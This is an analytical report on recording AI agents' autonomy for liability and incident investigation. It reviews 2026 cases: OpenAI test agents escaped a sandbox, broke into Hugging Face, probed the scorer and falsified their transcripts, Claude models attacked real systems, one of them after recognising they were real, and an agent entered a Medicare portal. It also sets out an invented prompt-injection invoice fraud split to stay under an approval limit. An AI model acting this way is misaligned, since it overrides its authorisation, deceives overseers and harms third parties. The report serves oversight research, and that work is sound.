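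Without such evidence, a record of approvals can make things worse for the person named in it. In Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, says that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI even though they lack the time or understanding to influence them. She calls this setting the human up for failure. The log would record the official's name next to the bad decision, but not that she had five minutes for each case. Fink adds that people aren't very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but are better at listening to the person whom the decision affects. She wants overseers to have tasks that humans can perform well.

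An article in the JOLT Digest, from Harvard's journal of law and technology, makes a similar complaint about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The article calls her a "liability sponge" who took the blame for failures in the automation's design. US safety investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A record showing only who was in the driver's seat would have implicated only her.

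### Should liability follow the level of autonomy?

One way to protect such people is to make liability depend on how much control they had. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes this for AI agents, using a five-level scale. At levels 1 and 2, the user oversees narrow tasks closely and would bear most of the liability. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility would start to move to the companies that built the agent. At level 5, where the agent works with minimal human involvement, developers and providers would bear more of it.

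Interface argues that a rule for agents modelled on British self-driving vehicle law would encourage developers to build better controls. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car isn't criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. For civil claims, a 2018 Act has insurers compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A developer worried about liability at level 5 might prefer to sell a level 4 agent that requests approval before it spends money.

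The principle is attractive, but applying it requires a record of the autonomy level in force when the harm occurred. That level can change during a session, as it can in Claude Code. Suppose an agent deletes a client's files at 13:20. The user says it was working by itself, and the developer says the user had set it to ask before each deletion. Under Interface's proposal, the agent's mode at that moment could determine which of them bears most of the liability, so both have a financial reason to give an inaccurate account. The developer may also hold the only log.

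Even a good record of the agent's autonomy level might not settle the dispute, since the agent could have needed approval to delete files but not to run a script that deleted them. Interface's brief is also unclear about who is responsible in the middle of the scale. Its summary says responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but a later passage says the user is still responsible at that level. Interface acknowledges that putting the levels into practice is a key challenge and recommends that developers log decisions and handoffs.

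A more basic objection is that if low control at the time of the harm were enough to reduce liability, a business could reduce its own by paying less attention. A business that sets up an agent to answer customers overnight has little control at 3 a.m., but it chose the tools, the permissions and the hours. Interface sees this danger and wants users to keep a duty of care in choosing and deploying agents. Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that the person who sets the agent's rules remains morally answerable for what it does, even without fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This is a moral claim, not a rule of liability, but it is a good reason to look at how someone configured an agent as well as at who was watching it.

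The comparison with cars also has two weaknesses. British law requires the authorities to approve a self-driving vehicle before it can use the roads, but no one gives AI agents a comparable approval. And when Interface published its brief, such vehicles weren't yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the liability rules worked.

### Evidence from outside the log

Courts can use evidence other than logs to decide who had control, as they did long before software kept records. Priya can testify about what she saw. Emails may show that the finance department wanted the customers removed, and a contract may require an engineer to approve every deletion. A copy of the settings can show which mode the agent was in. In the Air Canada case, the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal didn't need a trace to decide who was responsible for it.

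Courts also rarely need certainty. In a civil case, a judge may only have to decide which account is more likely, whereas Janssen's definition requires a record that gives the right answer every time. A log might show that the agent ran 60 commands in four minutes, while the building's door records show that Priya was out. Neither record has a field for approvals, but together they make it unlikely that she approved each command at her desk. Janssen's claim that a bare log can't establish such a finding is therefore sound when the log is the only evidence, but too pessimistic when a court can read it alongside other records.

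This reply works best when somebody was paying attention. If an agent ran overnight, there may be no witness to what it did. A contract shows what people were supposed to do, and the settings a company exports in March may differ from those of the previous September. A regulator responsible for hundreds of systems can't interview the staff behind each one. In Priya's case, testimony could establish what she meant by "don't ask again", and company policy could establish whether she had the right to say it. But unless the software recorded that it ran the command under her rule of 20 August, it might not occur to anyone to ask her.

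## What could investigators establish about autonomy in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Where the developer had kept full transcripts, investigators could usually establish what people had asked the agents to do and what the agents did beyond that. They had more trouble working out who could have stopped the agents. The organisations that the agents broke into knew far less, and some hadn't noticed the break-in.

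### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

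According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were publicly visible online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's own systems and copied private data and code.

Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help, but it could examine only its own records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but couldn't tell which model it used. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies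 say*.

Tens of thousands of actions in a weekend are good evidence of an AI agent, but they don't show who started it or whether that person wanted the attack. The traces on the victim's servers could be the same whether a criminal ordered the break-in or a laboratory's test went wrong.

The two companies solved this by comparing records. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to a store of files that contained Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face the next day, it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had found its agents using. Without those shared details, the companies would not have connected a test that had gone wrong at OpenAI to the unknown attacker at Hugging Face.

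### What the transcripts showed

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, and the third, from the non-profit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside the package service, with over 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

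About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The transcripts also contained the agents' instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

No human directed the attack, but an investigator who reported only that would miss much of the cause, because people's decisions also contributed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round an obstacle by unintended means.

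The board shows which agents were giving the orders, if no person was. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks traced back to it, often through other agents. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing it.

Some agents asked one another for approval. One asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agents didn't pursue the idea. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. A third proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and other agents approved it. Those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, but when the investigators had an AI tool review the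 episode, it suggested that their approval made the behaviour less worrying.

### The agents' motive

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, but METR's team (Wijk and colleagues) thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. By then, agents had found a way to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaw, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

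The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI tool labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most got both labels. When limited to one primary motive per agent, the tool labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. The investigators hadn't had time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Their reading seems somewhat more likely than OpenAI's.

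Investigators couldn't have determined the agents' motive from Hugging Face's records, because the agents would have searched the same files with either motive. The company drew a more modest conclusion from the agents' conduct. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do.

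A model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of why it acts, so it can't prove a motive. It is probably better evidence than usual here, because the agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. One agent wrote that its thoughts weren't necessarily logged.

### What METR's team could not establish

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

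Some transcripts were also false in places, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained clear examples. All the examples investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Protecting the entries from later changes wouldn't have helped, because they were wrong when they were recorded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave METR's team, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

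Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The team didn't catch it lying but isn't confident they would have noticed if it had. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad findings, which the messages and instructions support directly.

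Wijk and colleagues couldn't say whether a person had intervened to stop the agents, even with the transcripts and access to OpenAI's researchers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators think something outside the agents ended these runs, possibly a member of staff or a technical fault.

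Their agreement with OpenAI also left out the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response, so the company itself is the main source on who could have stopped the agents. OpenAI's account is fairly candid. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, security staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The events show that people had the information and the power to intervene, although the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp how important the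 agents' messages were.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text. METR had earlier set out what a full investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and accepted that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

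### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations in all.

Each of these runs was an exercise in which people had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. They told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they set no limits on where it could look. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

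From the victims' side, each case would have looked like an ordinary break-in. The transcripts show three models responding differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four of these runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials taken from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
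- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Nobody approved individual steps in any of these runs, so an autonomy scale would probably put them all at the same level. It would not capture the difference between an agent that stops when it finds it has gone too far and one that continues. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the access to misconfigured test environments, which is correct for all three models but doesn't distinguish between them.

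Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour. This view is convincing for the research model and least convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. In two of those four runs, the model concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic published its findings, it was still discussing an outside review with METR. To protect the affected organisations, it planned to release only one transcript, lightly redacted.

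### The Medicare portal and the delay before discovery

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent had the harmless task of researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there, all without authorisation.

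This is a clearer case of an agent exceeding its authority than Anthropic's, because nobody had asked it to attack anything. But OpenAI is the main source for the public account of what the agent did, including the statement that there is no evidence it saw patients' records. The Australian government has set up a task force to investigate.

OpenAI learned of the access in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September, 84 days after the access (dates from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

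The table compares how long the developers took to discover what their agents had done. The delay is a range where a company has given only the month of an event.

| Case | Break-in | Developer's discovery | Delay | Did the victim notice first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | No, for the two organisations that Anthropic had reached |
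| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | Apparently not |

The shortest delay is nine days, and OpenAI had help because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and could confirm the link. The delay would be 69 days if counted from 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others in the package service.

In the two slower cases, the developer had the transcripts and hadn't examined them for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days once it started looking. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The improvement is what one would expect if the main problem had been that nobody was reading the records, though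 one case isn't much evidence.

Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of old records for possible incidents. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

### The 80 to 90 percent in GTG-1002

In an earlier case, people did intend the attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

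Anthropic based the percentage on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, which is strong evidence that nobody was typing each command. It is weaker evidence for a percentage, which depends on what is counted. If the attackers spent a week choosing a target, and then Claude took 900 steps and they took 100, Claude would have taken 90 percent of the steps but played no part in choosing the target. Anthropic could also see only activity on its own service, so its total would leave out any work the group did elsewhere.

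Security researchers objected that outsiders couldn't check the report. It lacked the usual technical details, such as network addresses and samples of malicious files, which other companies could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its models appearing capable. But it disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials that didn't work, which made the model look less capable.

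The decisions people made are more informative than the percentage of work that was automated. By Anthropic's account, people approved the move from scouting a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of what data to take. This resembles level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. Most of the campaign's work was therefore automated, but people controlled the most important steps. A court deciding who was responsible would care much more about that control.

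### Investigating without the developer's transcripts

In all four cases, most of the evidence about human direction came from a developer examining its own models, with access to the prompts and often to the models' reasoning. A company investigating an accident with an agent it had bought may not be able to learn as much, because it may have only partial transcripts or none.

Investigators might need more than the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI had to raise its usage limits so that they could work through the data in time. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. A small business would have none of this support, although it would rarely need to investigate as many as 1,200 agents.

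A case from August 2026 is closer to what such a business might face. An AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), issued a notice about the incident the next day, based on a report by ABC News. The notice states that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't undo it. An investigator would need the assistant's settings and a record of the run to find out whether some broader permission covered the change. The gym's system might show only that someone had changed the list.

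## What should a record of autonomy contain, and what stands in the way?

A useful record of autonomy would show, for the action that caused the harm, what the agent was permitted to do alone, when a person was last involved, and on whose authority the agent acted. Two groups of researchers have listed what to record after an incident with an agent. The list from 2025 leaves out autonomy, and the one from September 2026 includes it but doesn't settle how to record it. Cost, privacy and trade secrets make fuller records harder to keep or share, but they are much better reasons for withholding an agent's prompts and reasoning than for leaving out the three facts above.

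### A list built from causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident, which they sort into three types:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
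- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible course or carry it out. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

One of their examples of cognitive errors involves a coding agent that has to add card payments to a website through the payment service Stripe. The agent might overlook code that already does part of the job, or fail to understand that subscribers pay every month. It might choose to build its own card form when Stripe has a safer one, or write code that doesn't handle errors.

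To find out which causes apply, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. Much of this is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into the incident report from what the developer or deployer keeps in case an investigator asks.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or only the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
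| System documentation | Links to public system cards, the exact version, harmless settings | Training and evaluation details, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, whether it needs a login | Each call and its result, errors, how the agent got access, the state of the tool before and after |

After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself so that they can rerun the events.

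Ezell and colleagues' main table has 18 rows, none of which concerns autonomy or approvals. Their appendices, which list possible causes and open problems, don't cover these either. The closest item is how the agent got access to a tool, which could be through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account the agent created. They also suggest asking users which accounts and permissions they had given the agent. An investigator with the complete logs could often find the approvals too, if the software recorded them.

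The omission is a little surprising, because the paper draws on methods from fields such as aviation. It describes an aviation scheme with four levels of cause, one of which is unsafe supervision. The three types of cause for agents include no equivalent, so an overseer who approves everything without looking doesn't fit easily into any of the three.

### A list built from expert advice

Pustozerova and colleagues include autonomy in their list. Two editorial authors compared agents with other AI systems and collected advice from 23 experts, who appear to be the paper's other authors. Each expert advised on their own field and doesn't necessarily agree with every part of the paper. The paper doesn't report testing the list on a real incident, so the list is best read as informed advice on what might be useful. It covers attacks on agents, though Pustozerova and colleagues think it could also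 be used for accidents.

The list has 17 elements. Three pairs of them set the design beside what happened:

- theoretical autonomy and effective autonomy
- the tools available to the agent, and the calls it made, with their arguments and responses
- the planned structure of a multi-agent system, and the agents that took part

The last pair matters because a coordinating agent may decide during the run which other agents to call, and may create temporary ones. A diagram of the design could therefore omit the agent that caused the damage.

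Other elements cover delegation. They are the full chain from the person or agent that started the task, the identity the agent used, and the trust boundaries (which components accept instructions or data from which others). Most of the rest are raw records, such as messages, reasoning and everything the agent read or changed.

### One incident under both lists

Suppose a furniture company uses three AI agents to handle its accounts. A bookkeeping agent sorts invoices, a checking agent compares each one with the company's orders, and a payment agent pays them. Payments under €5,000 need no approval. One evening Nadia, the accounts manager, asks the bookkeeping agent to clear the week's invoices and goes home. One invoice is a fake for €18,000 and contains a hidden instruction to pay it in four parts and skip the check. That night, the payment agent makes four payments of €4,500 using Nadia's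 login.

| | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Weak filtering of incoming email (system); hidden instruction (contextual); agent took a supplier's text for an order (cognitive) | No field |
| Model version and settings | In the report | No separate field |
| Tools | In the report: what the payment tool can do. Kept: the four calls | Available: email, order records, payments. Used: email, payments |
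| What the agents could do alone | No field | Theoretical autonomy: payments under €5,000 |
| What they did alone | No field, but the kept logs may show it | Effective autonomy: four payments without approval |
| Whose authority | Kept: the payment tool was opened with the user's credentials | Nadia's login; Nadia to bookkeeping agent to payment agent |
| Agents involved | Kept: logs of each agent | Planned: three. Took part: two |

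Ezell and colleagues' framework better explains why the fraud worked, and it would help the developer fix the email filter. The list from Pustozerova and colleagues makes it much easier to see how the company lost control. The checking agent never ran, and each payment stayed just below the limit at which Nadia would have seen it. An investigator would want both, and one form could combine them, because the complete logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep contain most of the evidence for the other list.

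Neither list has a separate field for who could have stopped the payments. If the bank texted Nadia at 02:10 and she was asleep, there is no obvious place to record that in either list.

### How to write autonomy down

The table's autonomy entries are easy to read because the incident is invented, but Pustozerova and colleagues give no rules for filling in these fields. They leave the question of how to document autonomy to future work. A company could therefore complete the effective autonomy field by writing only "high".

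Wang and colleagues suggest recording more specific facts alongside the agent's autonomy level: how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who suffered it. In the furniture company's case, the entry might read: "Four payments of €4,500, none approved. Last human input at 17:30 the day before, 31 actions before the first payment. Checkpoint at €5,000, not reached. Two payments recovered." Two people with the same logs would probably write nearly the same entry, but they would be unlikely to agree if they had to choose between "high" and "medium".

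Even a record that divides autonomy into only two bands can be useful. Wang and colleagues compared their two bands across types of failure. The high band contained 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody intervened in time, but only 5 of the 54 involving unhealthy emotional dependence. The first result follows partly from how the bands are defined, because users in the low band take part in every step and so rarely need to intervene. The second is more informative because it suggests that giving agents less freedom wouldn't address unhealthy emotional dependence.

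A record of theoretical autonomy also needs a time, because permissions can change while an agent works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. The person in charge sets the maximum authority, and the software works out what the agent may do within it, given the current evidence that the agent is safe. If market turmoil makes a trading agent's tests irrelevant, the software reduces what the agent may do and the version changes from 41 to 42, even though nobody has edited a rule. An order approved under version 41 but still queued then needs a new authorisation.

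Recording the version with each action would let an investigator look up what the agent was allowed to do at that moment. Shajari calls this the agent's "effective" authority, but it is a permission, so it corresponds to theoretical autonomy. It doesn't show what the agent did with that permission. Shajari has tested the system only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker.

### Volume and cost

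Pustozerova and colleagues suggest limiting the storage needed for an agent's full context by keeping a version number for documents that don't change, and full copies only of material that has no version or that the agent can edit. How to collect and store the rest efficiently is an open question.

The time needed to write records is a smaller problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it runs, which also produces a tamper-evident record, adds less than ten milliseconds. According to Surapani and colleagues, the links showing which information led to which action take the most resources to store and search at scale.

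Records of autonomy take up much less storage than the full context an agent works from. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its software saves about 400 kilobytes of context each time, that comes to 400 megabytes a day. Adding a 500-byte entry for each action, with the permission, the identity and any approval, would take another half a megabyte. These sizes are invented, and storing repeated text only once would shrink the saved context, but the gap would still be large.

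Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs of most runs for a default period, and keep them longer for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or handle weapons-related material.

### Personal data

Redaction and anonymised identifiers, the usual ways to protect personal data, aren't fully reliable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data protected in such ways. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields and limiting who can read them and for what purpose, but acknowledge that logs from several organisations need further work.

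Pustozerova and colleagues would match the detail to the reader, so that a court could see more than the public. For reports in general, they recommend using categories instead of free text, each broad enough to include many reports. Otherwise a rare combination, such as a furniture company with three accounting agents and four equal payments, could identify the company and perhaps Nadia.

This remedy can remove important detail from records of autonomy. In a free-text box, a company can explain that the agent split an invoice to stay under the limit. With broad categories, the same event might become "acted within permissions, no approval", which is accurate but leaves out the most important fact, that the agent got around the limit. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the categories and give the authority the explanation, replacing names with job titles such as "accounts manager",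 which are enough to show where the delegation began.

### Trade secrets

A company might fear that a report will reveal its prompts, code or training methods. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that someone could attack a system to get at confidential details in the report its owner must then file. Publishing only totals wouldn't fully solve this, since an attacker could file carefully designed reports and infer a competitor's data from how the totals change.

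Separating reporting from keeping evidence helps here, because sensitive material can stay with the company. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators examine it on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. They concede that the public would then rely on a few people, who may lack technical expertise, and suggest partial releases or regular summaries of trends.

Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving autonomy out of a record. The furniture company's €5,000 limit may be sensitive, since criminals could exploit it, but the company could disclose it to the authority in confidence. Recording whether a person approved a payment reveals nothing about how the model works.

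### Records that an agent or attacker can alter

Agents may change logs to hide what they did, either because they have been compromised or because their developers built them to do so. An attacker who knows what a reporting scheme covers can design an attack that the scheme won't record. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant records and warn that if agents write or analyse the reports, an attacker could manipulate those agents too.

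In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. Linking the entries with mathematical fingerprints exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed them all.

Zhao therefore wants every kind of important action to be recorded a second time, by a component that the agent doesn't control. The furniture company's bank already does this for payments. If the bank's record has four payments and the agent's log has three, the log is missing one. But the bank's record doesn't prove that the agent made the missing payment, because Nadia uses the same login. The agent would need its own login for that.

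Suppose the company claims that a person approves every payment. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that nobody can confirm this from the agent's own log alone, because the log would look the same if the agent had made one unapproved payment and left it out. Janssen's criterion is based on the same reasoning.

Proving that an agent acted alone once takes much less evidence than proving that it never did. It is enough to have one payment that certainly happened and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

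Having a second writer also increases the amount of data held about people. Zhao would keep only the fields needed to check the claim, and would limit access to them.

### Events that don't show what was decided

Some browser logs show only where someone clicked. Pustozerova and colleagues think methods from other areas of security might help translate those clicks into meaningful events. Ezell and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a browser agent's log consists of screenshots. The screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy, because the agreement came in an earlier session. Translation can't recover a decision that isn't in the log, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep details of each tool's state as well.

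Translation also has limits when the log is complete. Each entry reading "Paid €4,500" is clear, but four of them don't show that the agent made a single decision to split an invoice. The agent's written reasoning might show this, but it isn't always reliable. A simple check for several payments to one supplier in one night might be more dependable, but someone has to anticipate that pattern before they can write the check.

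### The burden of reporting

Long forms take time to fill in and read. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of their elements should be mandatory, and worry that too much administration could itself cause failures. Sidhu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a lack of agreement on what reports are for. A report meant to explain the causes of a case has to be longer than one that only flags it for investigation.

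Reporting in stages, as in the European Commission's draft, would reduce the burden. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that facts that are hard to assess early, such as the number of people harmed, could be optional or reported later.

The first stage of reporting should include the settings in force, the account the agent used and whether the log contains an approval, because the company can look these up within hours. Settings also need to be recorded early because someone may change them while repairing the damage. The full delegation chain and the number of actions since the last human input can wait for the final report.

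Automation could fill in many of these fields, but it wouldn't find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Aviation's protected reports

Companies and their staff also have to be willing to report. Pustozerova and colleagues note that concern about exposing intellectual property has contributed to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. They contrast this with European aviation, where Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with protections for the people involved. Reports are de-identified, which means removing details that would identify those people. Under "just culture", staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

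They think a similar approach could support reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act. It would be especially useful for approvals. An employee who has clicked "approve" 300 times in a day without reading is the best source on how closely anyone was supervising the agent, but she has a strong reason to keep quiet if her employer will blame her.

The comparison is weaker for companies. Just culture protects individual pilots, engineers and controllers, while Article 73 places the duty to report on the provider, which may face a fine or a lawsuit. De-identification is also harder when few companies make the product. Readers could probably guess the developer of a widely used coding agent from a description of its approval settings. The authority would still need to know the company, so only the version shared with others could omit its name.

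Leaving out identities also conflicts with recording delegation, because a court that has to decide who was responsible can do little with a delegation chain that identifies no one. Aviation shows that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the person reporting, but it doesn't settle how much of the same record a court should later be able to see.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose checking autonomy before anything goes wrong. A third party would issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent can operate. The certificate would cover only a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent. The issuer might be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

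The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and grant the certificate or ask for changes. For these tests, Feng and colleagues suggest their own method, which adds human help until the agent succeeds. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quick after a small change.

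A single test can disprove the claim that an agent operates no higher than a given level of autonomy, but tests can't fully prove it. An issuer might give the furniture company's payment agent 200 large invoices, see it request approval every time, and certify it at level 4, with the user as approver. If none of the tests contained an instruction to split an invoice into smaller payments, the issuer would miss that the agent can avoid approval that way.

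A certificate also describes theoretical autonomy, because the issuer grants it before the run and it sets a maximum. It would show level 4 both for an invoice that Nadia studied and approved and for the four payments she never saw. It could still help an investigator, because if the log shows an agent working above its certified level, either the tests missed something or someone has changed the agent.

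Two other proposals would connect certificates more closely to use. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), agents with more autonomy must pass more test scenarios with a higher pass mark, and a run complies only if every step stays within the permitted actions, subject areas and rules. The fake invoice's four payments might all pass this check unless a rule covered the total paid to a supplier.

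*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) examines a design in which a platform continuously compares certificates with live data from the agents. The design still lacks formal procedures for renewing a certificate, revoking it in an emergency, and deciding what an agent may do while its certificate is suspended. Businesses that often add tools to their agents would need the renewal procedure most.

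### Who has adopted any of these fields?

Adoption is partial so far. The OECD's optional question about maximum autonomy covers theoretical autonomy. For effective autonomy, Kumar and colleagues label the authority exercised in each event and whether the agent or a person took the harmful step, but they rely on public sources, and companies have no duty to supply the facts. The list from Pustozerova and colleagues dates only from September 2026, so a regulator is unlikely to have adopted it yet.

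Engineers have begun to propose formats for logs. Several are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless someone renews them:

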